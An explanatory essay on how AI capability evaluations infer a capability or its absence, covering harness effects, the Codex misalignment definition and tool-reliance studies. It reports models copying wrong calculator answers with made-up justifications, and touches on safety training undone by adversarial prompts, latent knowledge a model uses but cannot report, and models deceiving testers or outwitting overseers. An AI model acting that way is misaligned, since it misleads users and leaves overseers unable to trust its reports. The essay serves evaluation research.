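# Can evaluators assume that a model never needs a given capability? Need, absence and the burden of evidence in capability claims

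## What it means to say that a model has or lacks a capability

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers, independent testers and governments use these evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release, whether it can do a given job and how it compares with other models. Evaluators can't test for everything, so they also have to decide which capabilities to leave out. One reason to leave out a capability is that the model never needs it for its work.

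Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that uses a large language model to build web pages. One of the company's tests measures whether the model can exploit buffer overflows, which are programming errors that let data spill into neighbouring memory and can give an attacker a way in. An evaluator finds thousands of finished web pages in the logs and no buffer overflow exploits, and drops the test because "the model never needs that skill". This could mean that building web pages doesn't require the skill, that the model has the skill but doesn't use it, or that the model lacks it. The team can be sure that no user will ever get an exploit out of the assistant only if the model lacks the skill. The logs provide no evidence of that, because no user in them asked for an exploit.

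### From a task to a score to a claim

Evaluators have to infer a model's capabilities from its performance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do mathematics. She picks a task, multiplying three-digit whole numbers, and writes 1,000 such problems. She runs the model on them and scores its answers with a metric, such as the share that are correct or their average distance from the truth. She then has to infer from the score whether the model can do mathematics, and she can be wrong in either direction. The model may have succeeded by a shortcut, or failed for a reason unrelated to mathematics.

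*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind evaluations, argues that most of them skip this last step and treat the score as a measurement of capability without defining "capability". As a remedy, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends validity theory, which psychological testing uses to argue from test scores to traits that researchers cannot observe. One of the questions in validity theory is whether a test resembles the conditions in which people will use the model. The evaluator has a point here, because a buffer-overflow test resembles nothing in the web-page assistant's daily work. But while resemblance to daily work is the right standard for predicting how the assistant will do that work, it is a poor standard for finding out what a malicious user could get from the model.

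### Capability and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a person is able to do from what the person does on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and illustrates it with a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. Language models can also fail for incidental reasons, such as the layout of the prompt (the text a user or tester enters) or the required form of the answer. A model that cannot reply in the format a false-belief test requires may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. A model's capability is therefore what it would reliably succeed at under suitable conditions, as distinct from its performance, which is what it does in a particular test.

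A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes a test to the model and passes the model's responses back. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported that one model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model carry notes forward. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The technology news site TNW, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, described how the 99.9% then spread in the press beside a score of 7.8% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW had printed the same pair itself. Because the older model had played with the standard harness, the like-for-like comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%.

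Whether the 99.9% belongs to the model alone or to the model together with its harness depends on where one draws the model's boundary. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its architecture and its parameters, the learned numbers that fix how it turns input into output. Prompts, tools and settings count as background conditions, like the lighting in an examination room. Harding and Sharadin accept that very elaborate scaffolding (their word for the software around a model) makes a new system, and they consider the choice of boundary largely a convention. An evaluator may choose differently, but she has to tell readers which boundary she chose. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, want reports to state the system's version, its settings,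 its tools and how much computation it had.

### Succeeding when the model "tries"

This definition of capability depends on what "reliably" and "suitable conditions" mean, and Harding and Sharadin try to make both terms precise. They start from an old proposal about people, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010): someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried. A trained tennis player miles from any court still has the general ability to serve, because she would serve if she were on a court with a racket and a ball and tried to. *Abilities* uses the word "ability" only for agents. Harding and Sharadin take no side on whether models are agents, and point out that people already speak of what a particle detector is able to detect.

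A simpler definition leaves out trying and counts a model as capable if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most practitioners use something like this definition, but they object that a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. They cite work from 2019 on BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT succeeded largely by using crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance fell when researchers wrote examples in which those rules gave the wrong answer.

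On one account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the test questions when it "tries" to do X.

A model tries to do X, in the sense used here, when "it is doing X" explains its output better than any rival description. This does not imply that the model has a will. A tester can check whether a model is trying to do X by changing the input. The output should change when she alters something that matters to X and stay the same when she alters something that does not. For example, suppose a model asked for 23 + 34 answers 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when she replaces 23 with 24, but not when she asks instead for "the sum of 23 and 34". Now suppose the prompt first tells the model to output 57 whatever comes next. The model still answers 23 + 34 correctly, but it also answers 57 when 23 is replaced with 24, so it is repeating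 a number and not adding. A model that adds badly still counts as trying to add if its wrong answers change with the numbers and not with the phrasing.

To evaluate a model in this way, the tester discards every output that was not an attempt and measures how often the rest succeed under several sets of conditions. Harding and Sharadin warn that the verdict is weak if the remaining attempts cover only a narrow range of questions. Their check also cannot distinguish between two processes that always produce the same outputs, and in a task such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the tester has no harmless change to make. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest looking inside the model.

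The analysis helps explain the effects of safety training. Developers commonly train a model on people's preferences between its answers so that it refuses harmful requests. On Harding and Sharadin's account, this mostly makes the model try less often to write hate speech, for example, without changing how well it would do if it tried. That is consistent with how easily adversarial prompts or a little further training bring the behaviour back.

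But suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could draw out an attempt. The model might still succeed if it tried, in which case the analysis credits it with the capability, although most people would say that the training had removed it. Philosophers have discussed the same problem in people, such as someone who would do a thing if she tried but cannot bring herself to try. Harding and Sharadin mention a repair, which is to ask whether some action is practically available to the model by which it would end up doing X. Availability is measured by the probability that the model produces text that counts as that action. For a model that always refuses, that probability is close to zero, so the model lacks the capability under this revised analysis.

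The repair gives the expected result for the model as it stands, but it does not settle what to say when somebody copies the parameters and trains the refusals away. Harding and Sharadin hold that the retrained model is, strictly, a different model, though they grant that if the retraining took little effort, that would be indirect evidence that the original had the capability all along. A perfect filter on a model's output raises a similar problem, because the product can no longer do the harmful thing but the model inside it still can. The claim "it lacks the capability" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what "it" is and what other people are able to do to it.

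### Absent, partly present, robustly present

A claim about a capability can be that the model lacks it completely, has it in part, or has it robustly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) draws a similar division for each task, using the probability that the model solves it within a fixed computing budget. If that probability is below a tiny bound, ε, success is practically impossible. If it is above a second bound, δ, the model solves the task reliably. In between, results vary from one try to the next. This division applies to single tasks, but a capability covers many. An evaluator would therefore want to know whether a model with half of a capability solves every task about half the time, or always solves half of the tasks and never the rest.

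An evaluator who claims that a model robustly has a capability needs evidence from a wide range of tests. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. More successes on the first tutor's tests would not strengthen the claim that the student understands arithmetic, and the failures on the other tests are hard to reconcile with it.

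When a model has a capability only in part, evaluators need to describe where it succeeds and where it fails. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) groups test items that share the same conditions into "slices" and looks for a stable pattern of success or failure within each slice. A single failed item is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, because the model's output may have been unstable, the question may have been ambiguous, or the scoring software may have misidentified the answer.

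Complete absence is the most demanding of the three, since it covers every slice and every way of posing the question. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance across a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline. A poor average cannot establish complete absence, because one unusual prompt might still work every time. The paper therefore separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt or an intervention on the running model can bring out, from absent ones, which the model could acquire only through training, though the average looks the same for both.

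### Why presence is easier to show than absence

A model has a capability if, under at least one set of conditions, its success rate on the task reaches the level that counts as reliable. It lacks the capability if its success rate stays below that level under all conditions. An evaluator can therefore show that a model has a capability by finding one set of conditions that works, but to show that the model lacks it, she has to rule out every set, including those with prompts and tools that nobody has thought of yet.

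A single success can show that a model is able to do a task at all, if luck and copying are ruled out, but not that it can do the task reliably. Philosophers disagree about even the first point. Somebody who rolls a six was, in a thin sense, able to roll a six, but had no control over the die. Kikkert, in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, describes a novice who happens to solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, and few people would call that an ability. *Abilities and Success* treats the matter as a real tension, because it is odd to deny that people could do what they in fact did, but also odd to credit them with an ability that they did not control.

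In practice, how much one success tells an evaluator depends on how likely it was to happen by chance. A model that picks a whole number from 50 to 60 at random gives the right answer to 23 + 34 one time in eleven. A program that strings text together at random will not, in any realistic time, write a working exploit for software it has not encountered before. One such exploit therefore shows that a model can write one, though not that it can do so reliably. For a dangerous capability, that may be all the evaluator needs to know. Harding and Sharadin accept that the required reliability varies with the stakes.

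A single failure shows far less, because it does not determine s(B) even under the conditions of the test, and a low s(B) under those conditions does not guarantee a low s(B) under others. The test that the web-page evaluator dropped illustrates this. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, recount that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A project named Naptime then put new scaffolding around the same model, which exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. More recently, OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), described a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's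 own harness. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but one set of conditions under which a model succeeds is enough to show that it has the capability, whoever finds them.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper one, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of it. They are surely right about a failed test taken alone, but failures may still be evidence that a capability is absent. Barnett and Thiergart also allow an exception in principle. Where the worry is misuse by people, evaluators need to consider only what people could draw out of the model, so testers who are better at this than any attacker could support a claim of absence. This narrows the range of B, which makes the claim easier to defend but also means it covers less, since it would not hold for a model acting on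 its own with skills that no tester had found.

The web-page evaluator had only logs of ordinary work. Whether she was entitled to drop the test depends on the answers to three questions. What does it mean to say that a model's behaviour needs a capability, or never needs it? When nobody has evidence either way, who should have to provide it, the person who thinks the capability matters or the person who wants to ignore it? And if a failed test does not show that a capability is absent, what would?

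## Inferring a capability from a task that needs it

The web-page evaluator reasoned from need in order to dismiss a capability. People more often reason from need in order to credit a model with one: the model solved a problem, the problem can't be solved without multiplying, so the model can multiply. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made this inference part of a definition. Their paper introduced Codex, a GPT language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from the website GitHub. An appendix to the paper counts a model as capable of a task X if it has the capacity, possibly latent, to perform X, and gives two conditions that are each enough to show this:

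1. Somebody can get the model to perform X by wording the prompt well, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on far less data than its original training used, by editing its internals, or by some other technique that draws on what is latent in the model and adds nothing new.
2. Somebody can construct a different task, Y, that the model is capable of, and "we know the model needs to do X" to solve it.

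A model that meets neither condition might still be capable of X, because the paper presents each condition only as sufficient for the capability. The definition therefore gives evaluators two ways to show that a model has a capability, but no way to show that it lacks one.

Chen and colleagues wanted a definition of capability to separate two explanations for bad code. A model may be unable to write better code, or it may be able to but not do so. Greater capability should fix the first problem, but the second might persist or get worse as models improve. In the appendix, they set out to detect the second. They started from the view that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue its prompt in the manner of its training data than as "trying" to help the user. If that is right, Codex will follow insecure code with more insecure code, even if it can write secure code.

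The appendix calls a model misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, provided that the model can output A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. Showing that a model is misaligned therefore requires showing that it has two capabilities, at least one of which it has just failed to display.

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, later wrote in *What is the alignment problem?* that it is generally very hard to prove that a system could do something if it doesn't do it. He imagines a customer service representative who doesn't answer a question. She may not know the answer, or her employer may have told her not to give it, and the caller can't easily find out which without snooping around the call centre. The second condition in the Codex definition seems to avoid this difficulty, because it lets a tester establish X without seeing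 the model do X.

### Buggy examples and buggy code

The Codex experiment used HumanEval, a set of hand-written Python problems that the same paper introduced. Each problem gives the model the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and software runs the completed function against a handful of tests.

For 30 of the problems, Chen and colleagues wrote a solution with a subtle bug. They ran Codex models of several sizes on 158 problems, preceding each problem with three worked examples from other problems. The examples were either all correct or all subtly buggy. They also ran the models without examples for comparison. Some prompts included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, to a low 0.2.

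The errors were subtle. In one buggy example, a function takes the names of two planets and should return the planets whose orbits lie between them. The code finds both planets in a list ordered by distance from the Sun and returns those after the first and before the second. It correctly returns Saturn and Uranus for Jupiter and Neptune, but for Earth and Mercury it returns nothing instead of Venus, because the programmer forgot that a user might name the outer planet first.

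Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing the model to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. These results come from early models, the largest of which solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem, and they don't show what current models do. They are still a good case for studying how researchers infer capability from a score.

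### From the result to "capable"

The experiment directly showed only that the models wrote worse code after buggy examples. Chen and colleagues inferred that the models were capable of better code from their performance after correct examples. This inference applies the first condition, with the correct examples as the prompt that brings out the capability.

The deduction is sound, but it leaves open whether the models could still write good code after reading the buggy examples. A model might do worse simply because the input was strange, which would be a failure of robustness rather than misalignment. The appendix calls this worry probably the most important one. It argues that the prompts should not have been strange to Codex, because GitHub holds plenty of poor code and the bugs were of a common sort, such as off-by-one errors. This is plausible, but it is an argument about the training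 data, and the experiment did not measure how unfamiliar the prompts were.

The appendix infers the other capability, telling when the user wants correct code, from an assumption that the model could easily be fine-tuned to detect the instruction to write correct code. The small improvement that the instruction produced is some evidence that the model has this capability. But the phrase "correct code" might have made the model more likely to write the sort of code that usually follows such a phrase, even if nothing in the model distinguishes users by what they want.

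The second condition does not fill this gap. Codex wrote buggier code after buggy examples, and a defender of the experiment might argue that the examples could not have made a difference unless Codex could recognise bugs. But a model can pick up a careless style from three careless examples without being able to tell whether any given function is correct. The published experiment does not rely on the defender's argument, and neither of its steps from result to capability uses the second condition.

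Beth Barnes, who also co-wrote the paper, repeated the definition a few weeks later on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Her post, *Call for research on evaluating alignment (funding + advice available)* (2021), invited people to look for similar failures in other models. The comments include an everyday use of the second condition and the objection to it.

In the everyday use, one participant in the thread treats adding one-digit numbers as something you need to be able to do to add three-digit numbers. Suppose a little fine-tuning makes a model better at three-digit sums. That would seem to imply better knowledge of one-digit sums, and if the model does no better when asked for a one-digit sum directly, its answers don't reflect that knowledge. The participant expected some version of this to happen by default, because the fine-tuned model might have learned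 to do only three-digit sums. The participant also admitted having no precise test for when fine-tuning is light enough to reveal existing knowledge without adding any, which is a problem for the first condition too.

The column method that people learn at school doesn't show that a model needs one-digit sums to do three-digit sums. It explains why the dependence seems obvious to people who learned to add that way.

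### What a tester can know from outside

Another commenter in the thread asked whether the second condition was supposed to work for a tester who treats the model as a black box, seeing what goes in and what comes out but nothing in between. The commenter thought that it could not. The argument, with its steps written out, is this:

1. To apply the second condition, the tester has to know that the model needs to do X in order to solve Y.
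2. From outside, the most she can know is that solving Y needs some task Z whose output logically entails the output of X. Z might be X itself, but it might be something else.
3. A model can do Z, and get from there to Y, without ever doing X.
4. So when the model solves Y, the tester cannot conclude that it is capable of X unless she has detailed knowledge of its internals.

The commenter illustrates the third and least familiar step with a case in which Z consists of two facts, X and A. The model goes straight from Z to the answer. X alone would have been enough, but nothing in the model represents that Z can be split into X and A, or that X is sufficient.

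One could try to save the second condition by relaxing it, so that a model counts as capable of X whenever it does something that entails X. The commenter replies that this would require logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what one knows. No real system comes near that. For example, the digits of a very large number determine its prime factors, but a model that can write the number down may have no practical way of finding them, and nobody would say it can factor the number just because it wrote it down.

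According to the commenter, success at Y, seen from outside, shows that the model contains enough information for X. A model needs that information to be capable of X, but it can have the information and still lack the capability.

The Codex paper gives a reason to take the second step seriously, in a passage unrelated to alignment. Chen and colleagues scored programs by running them. They rejected the older practice of comparing a program's text with a reference solution because many different programs do the same job. They would not have inferred from a passing score that Codex had written the reference solution. The commenter argues that a tester should be equally careful about inferring what computation the model used to produce its program.

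### Does 17 × 24 exceed 300?

Suppose a tester asks a model whether 17 × 24 is more than 300, and the model correctly answers yes. In the terms of the definition, Y is the comparison with 300 and X is the multiplication, which gives 408. It seems that the model must have worked out 408 to know the answer.

It could have used a rough estimate. Seventeen is more than 15 and 24 is more than 20, so the product must be more than 15 × 20, which is 300. This reasoning settles the question with certainty and never produces 408. It doesn't even contain enough information to produce 408, because 18 × 25 would pass the same check. The tester simply made a mistake about the task: the comparison doesn't need the exact product. (The model might also have guessed, which would succeed half the time, or stored the answer as a lookup table does.)

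A careful tester will respond by making the task harder, asking whether 17 × 24 is more than 407, so that a rough estimate is no longer enough. The model can still answer correctly without finding 408, by dividing 407 by 17. The result is 23 with 16 left over, so 17 × 24 must be more than 407.

The division does entail 408, though. If 407 is twenty-three seventeens plus 16, then replacing the 16 with another seventeen gives 408. This is the commenter's Z. The model's output logically determines the product, but whether the model could also state the product depends on whether it can take one more step, which the question didn't require.

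The harder question was still an improvement because it ruled out a rough estimate, and a model that answers correctly at 407 has shown that it has more information about the product than one that answers correctly at 300. The tester can also repeat the question with different thresholds. If she knows that the product is a whole number between 1 and 1,023, ten well-chosen comparisons will identify it, and she can write "408" in her notes although the model has only said yes or no. Whether the model can multiply then depends on where she draws the boundary between the model and its tester, as it did with the harness in the ARC-AGI-3 results. The model can find the product together with a tester who asks ten questions, but on its own it has shown only that it can compare the product with a threshold.

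### Is "close enough" good enough?

Someone replying to the commenter in the thread conceded the main point, that the second condition needs some assumptions about what the model is doing internally, but hoped that these could be loose. A model that knows "X and A" but not X on its own may be close enough to knowing X for practical purposes, because a little thought or learning might bring it to X. The practical purpose here was safety, specifically whether the model could use its knowledge of X in a plan that outwits people who don't know X.

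The strength of this reply depends on how far Z is from X. For 407 the distance is one addition, and it would be pedantic to deny that a model which can do the division has the product within reach. For the prime factors, the distance may be more computation than anyone can carry out. So "close enough" doesn't justify the inference in general. An evaluator who relies on it has to say how much prompting, thinking time or training would take the model from Z to X. The obvious way to find out is to try, which brings her back to the first condition.

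The commenter had said that the first condition should work whenever the second does, which would make the second redundant. If the model can separate X from A, a suitable prompt or fine-tuning should get it to perform X. If no such technique succeeds, the commenter would expect that the model is not capable of X, at least if it isn't deceiving its testers.

The reply also answered this by suggesting that the part of a model that works out X might be connected to the part that makes plans but not to the part that produces output. No amount of prompting or fine-tuning would then get the model to state X, but X would still affect what it does. People also have knowledge that they use all the time but can't put into words.

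*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses a closely related problem. It imagines a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show if a sequence of actions is carried out. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really going on. The model "knows" about the tampering (the quotation marks are ARC's), but its predictions cover only what will appear on camera, and ARC asks how to train it to report the rest. The reason for calling this knowledge is that the model seems to have to keep track of the tampering to get the pictures right. That is an inference from need, and the commenter's objection applies to it too, since the model may keep track of something that entails tampering without representing tampering as such.

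If models can use knowledge that they cannot report, the second condition isn't redundant, since it would cover capabilities that the first misses. But those capabilities are the hardest to confirm from outside the model. A tester who can elicit X directly doesn't need to infer it from a task that needs it. When she can't elicit it, the inference rests on assumptions about the model's internals that only experiments on those internals could check.

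The commenter made two points in reply, and both seem right. The first is that a tester who relies on loose assumptions can say she has good evidence that the model is capable of X, but not that she has shown it. And if she has tried and failed to get X by prompting and fine-tuning, she also has some evidence against the capability, so she will seldom be entitled to much confidence. This weakens the argument from need less than it may seem to. The definition asks for a task that we *know* needs X, and there may be no such task outside a model's internals. But evaluators routinely act on evidence that falls short of knowledge, and the tester's evidence improves as she rules out other routes to Y, as she did when she moved the threshold from 300 to 407.

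Second, a model might do arithmetic internally and be unable to output the result. When a tester argues that Y needs X, X is usually a step inside the model, such as computing a product, rather than a behaviour, such as writing the product down. This matters for how Barnes and her co-authors meant to use the argument, because their definition of misalignment requires that the model be capable of *outputting* what the user wanted. An argument from need would show at most that the model performs some step internally, which does not prove that it is misaligned.

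Evaluators should therefore decide whether they are worried about what a model can output or what it can do internally. If the danger is that a user will get instructions for an attack from a model, the model has to be able to output them, and a step it takes internally but can't express is of little use to the attacker. If the danger is that a model acting on its own will exploit something its overseers haven't noticed, the internal step may be enough. Readers can't tell which kind of ability was found if a report states only that the model "can do X".

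The objection doesn't justify concluding that a model lacks a capability. A rough estimate is enough to compare 17 × 24 with 300 without finding 408, but a particular model may not make the comparison that way, and one that does may still be able to multiply.

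## Two readings of "the model never needs this capability"

The claim that a model never needs multiplication to compare 17 × 24 with 300 can mean that a rough estimate would be enough, or that this particular model makes the comparison without multiplying. Evaluators can easily prove the first and then act as if they had proved the second.

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support assistant that uses a language model. When a customer returns three shirts that cost £18.40 each before a 15% discount, the assistant sends 3 × 18.40 × 0.85 to a calculator program and tells the customer to expect the result, £46.92. The shop's evaluator proposes to skip the arithmetic tests. He argues that the assistant never needs arithmetic because it has a calculator.

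### What each reading claims

Let C be the capability in question, which here is the model's own arithmetic. The evaluator's sentence has two readings:

- **Trivial:** for every finite set of behaviours, there is some conceivable system that produces all of them and lacks C.
- **Substantive:** in every situation within a stated range D, this model produces its behaviour without relying on C. If somebody removed C, the model would still produce the behaviour.

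The trivial reading is that some possible system never needs the capability. Describing one such system proves this, even if nobody will ever build it, so nothing about the shop's assistant follows from it. The substantive reading is that the assistant itself never needs the capability in any situation, and a single situation in which it relies on its own arithmetic refutes that.

### A proof by lookup table

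The proof uses a lookup table. A program could store every refund question that the assistant has ever answered, along with its answer. When a question comes in, the program finds it on the list and prints the answer. If the question isn't there, the program prints nothing. This program reproduces everything the assistant has done, but it can't do arithmetic, since it will fail as soon as the shop changes a price. The same construction works for any finite list and for any capability that a system would have to show on inputs beyond the list.

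The philosopher Ned Block described the best-known table of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anybody types. The view comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, and Block imagines programmers listing every one in which one party's replies are sensible. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them. Block wrote that such a machine has "the intelligence of a toaster",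 even though it could reply sensibly for the whole hour.

Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to him, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. Whoever is right about intelligence, behaviour is enough to expose the refund table, because the table will fail on a new price.

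Block's machine would need an enormous memory. He considers an estimate that an hour's test takes about 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He mainly answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, although he adds that the laws of physics might allow it too, for instance if matter somewhere can be divided without limit. His main answer is a fair reply to a definition of intelligence, because one possible counterexample refutes a definition. But the shop's evaluator is predicting what an existing assistant will do, and the mere possibility of Block's machine is no evidence about that.

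### Why a real model is not that table

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different prompts of 20 tokens, the length of a short complaint about a shirt. A table covering them all would need an entry for each. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque estimated that the largest store anyone could then build would hold about 10²⁰ numbers. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it can't be storing a separate answer for every prompt.

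Most of those prompts are gibberish, though, and a much smaller table might cover what people type. Millière and Buckner (2024) take this possibility seriously in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Neural networks can memorise millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no rule to learn, and a language model's training data includes a large part of the internet. Millière and Buckner suggest treating "this model is only a lookup table" as a hypothesis to refute, and argue that the evidence does refute it.

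Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes some of that evidence. Researchers trained a small language model on records of Othello games, leaving out a quarter of the possible lines of play. When they tested it on ordinary games, including the omitted lines, 99.98% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for a model trained without the gap. A table of memorised games could not have produced that result. Yetman adds that such tests don't establish what a model does instead of looking things up. In the shop's case, they make it unlikely that the assistant is a giant table of conversations, but they don't show that it does arithmetic.

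Levesque goes further and argues that some tasks can't be done without the capability. He imagines a person in a room who can't add, but who is handed a page with twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum. A book that listed every answer would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. A pamphlet would be enough if it contained a grid of the sums of single digits and instructions for working through the columns from the right and carrying. Levesque thinks a person who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, even if nobody tells him so. Any other method that fits in the physical universe would also have to take the numbers apart and combine partial results, and Levesque would call that addition too. With only two ten-digit numbers, there are 10²⁰ possible questions. A real device might just hold that many answers, so the person could look up the sum without being able to add.

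This is a better argument from need than most, because it rules out the table by counting. But it works only if the range of questions is huge and there is no outside help. Levesque says he would probably forbid the person to phone a friend or use a calculator, and the shop's assistant has a calculator. The assistant may also face only a small range of questions. If the shop has 200 prices and four discount rates, and nobody returns more than nine of anything, a table with 7,200 entries covers every refund for a single product. A programmer could write that in an afternoon. So a system without arithmetic is practically as well as logically possible for this job, and whether the assistant is such a system is still open.

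### Making the need true by definition

The proof by lookup table assumed that C also covers questions that are not on the list. Suppose someone who thinks the assistant does need arithmetic defines C as "giving the right refund for the questions on the list". The table then has C, and so does any other system that reproduces the list. "The task needs C" is now true by definition for every possible system, so it is as uninformative as the trivial reading.

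People seldom define a capability so crudely, but they may define arithmetic as whatever turns prices and quantities into correct totals. On that definition the assistant does arithmetic when it calls the calculator, and the evaluator loses the argument even though nobody has learned anything about the assistant. Levesque's use of "addition" is a little like this, since he is willing to apply the word to any piecemeal way of getting the sums, however odd. We can conclude from his argument that a system in that room must add in some way, but not whether it adds the way people do.

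Whether the assistant needs C is an open question only if the definition of C allows a system to give the right refund without it. For the shop, C could be "with no tools, the model gives the correct total for up to five prices in at least 95% of attempts". A tester can measure that separately from the refunds, and the assistant may or may not need it.

### Absent, idle or dispensable

"It never needs arithmetic" also runs together three claims about the assistant and its job:

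- Arithmetic is **absent**: the model lacks it.
- Arithmetic is **idle**: the model has it but does not use it within D.
- Arithmetic is **dispensable**: somebody could build a system that gives the right refunds without it.

Consider three assistants that all call the calculator for every refund. While the calculator works, their logs are identical.

| Assistant | Calculator is right | Calculator is wrong | Calculator is down |
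|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot do sums and copies the calculator | Right refund | Wrong refund | No refund, or an invented one |
| Can do sums but copies the calculator | Right refund | Wrong refund | Right refund |
| Can do sums and trusts its own answer | Right refund | Right refund | Right refund |

Let D be the situations in which the calculator is right. Arithmetic is dispensable in D, because an assistant that can't do arithmetic still gives the right refunds. It doesn't follow that arithmetic is absent or idle in any other assistant. The assistant that trusts its own answer, for example, has arithmetic and uses it. Absence and idleness don't imply each other either, because arithmetic can be idle only in a model that has it.

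A capability can be absent or idle without being dispensable. If the calculator is taken away and the range of sums is too wide for any table to hold, then by Levesque's argument nothing will give the right totals without arithmetic. A model could still lack arithmetic and get the totals wrong, or be able to do the sums but leave that ability idle by referring every customer to a human colleague. In both cases, the job still requires arithmetic. To infer that arithmetic is dispensable, an evaluator also needs the premise that the model does the job. If arithmetic is idle, the evaluator must also know that someone could remove it without damaging anything the model does use.

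(If "could build" means only "could conceive of", the lookup table makes every capability dispensable for every finite job. The claim is then true whatever the model is like, so nobody can use it to find out what the model is like.)

On the substantive reading, the claim is true of a model that does its job throughout D without using C, whether or not it has C. It is also true of a model that works out every refund to check the calculator but would have given the same answers without checking. That model uses arithmetic but doesn't need it. So establishing that the assistant never needs arithmetic doesn't establish whether it can do any.

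The shop may not care, but the evaluator of the web-page assistant had to, because she wanted to be sure that no user could get an exploit out of it. An unused capability is available to the first user who asks for it. Yetman uses a map of Toronto to distinguish carrying information from representing something, but the example also helps here. The map carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. A driver who navigates by the map doesn't use that information, but a detective might.

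Tests of how well an assistant does its job usually can't distinguish these cases. *τ-bench* (2024) has models act as customer-service agents for a simulated shop and a simulated airline, with tools and company rules. According to *Counsel* (2026), the benchmark compares the company's final database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information, such as the price. This is a sensible test of whether customers get what they are owed, but all three assistants in the table would pass it if they had a reliable calculator.

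### When the calculator fails

Real models have behaved like more than one of these assistants. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 sums, each with a calculator result made wrong by changing a digit, shifting the size of the number or flipping its sign. The models tended to copy the wrong result and often made up a justification for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 47% below the same models' best without a calculator. So the models could do much of this arithmetic but stopped doing it when they were shown a calculator's answer. Warning them that the tool could make mistakes restored some of the lost accuracy. GPT-3.5, when asked to reason step by step, went from 46% correct to 81%.

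Newer models sometimes do the opposite. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave eight models school-level word problems and a calculator that had a 15% chance of returning a wrong answer on each call. The instructions told the models to use the calculator and did not mention that it might be wrong. In one run the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 instead, without calling the calculator again or mentioning the error. Depending on the model, between 10% and 85% of the errors whose effect the researchers could trace were silently corrected in this way. Claude Opus 4.8 did not get the 6 from the calculator, though remembering that 2 × 3 is 6 may not count as arithmetic.

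An evaluator who counted calculator calls in these runs would have concluded that the models relied on the calculator for arithmetic, as the shop's evaluator did from the same kind of log. But as long as the calculator is right, a model that copies its answers writes the same number as a model that would overrule a wrong one.

How a model uses its calculator also depends on the task. Adeniji and colleagues also set chemistry questions that depended on molecular energies from a database, which the models had no way to recompute. Several models had re-run the calculator to check it on the word problems, but none did so on the chemistry questions. What an evaluator learns about a model's use of its calculator in one task may therefore not carry over to another.

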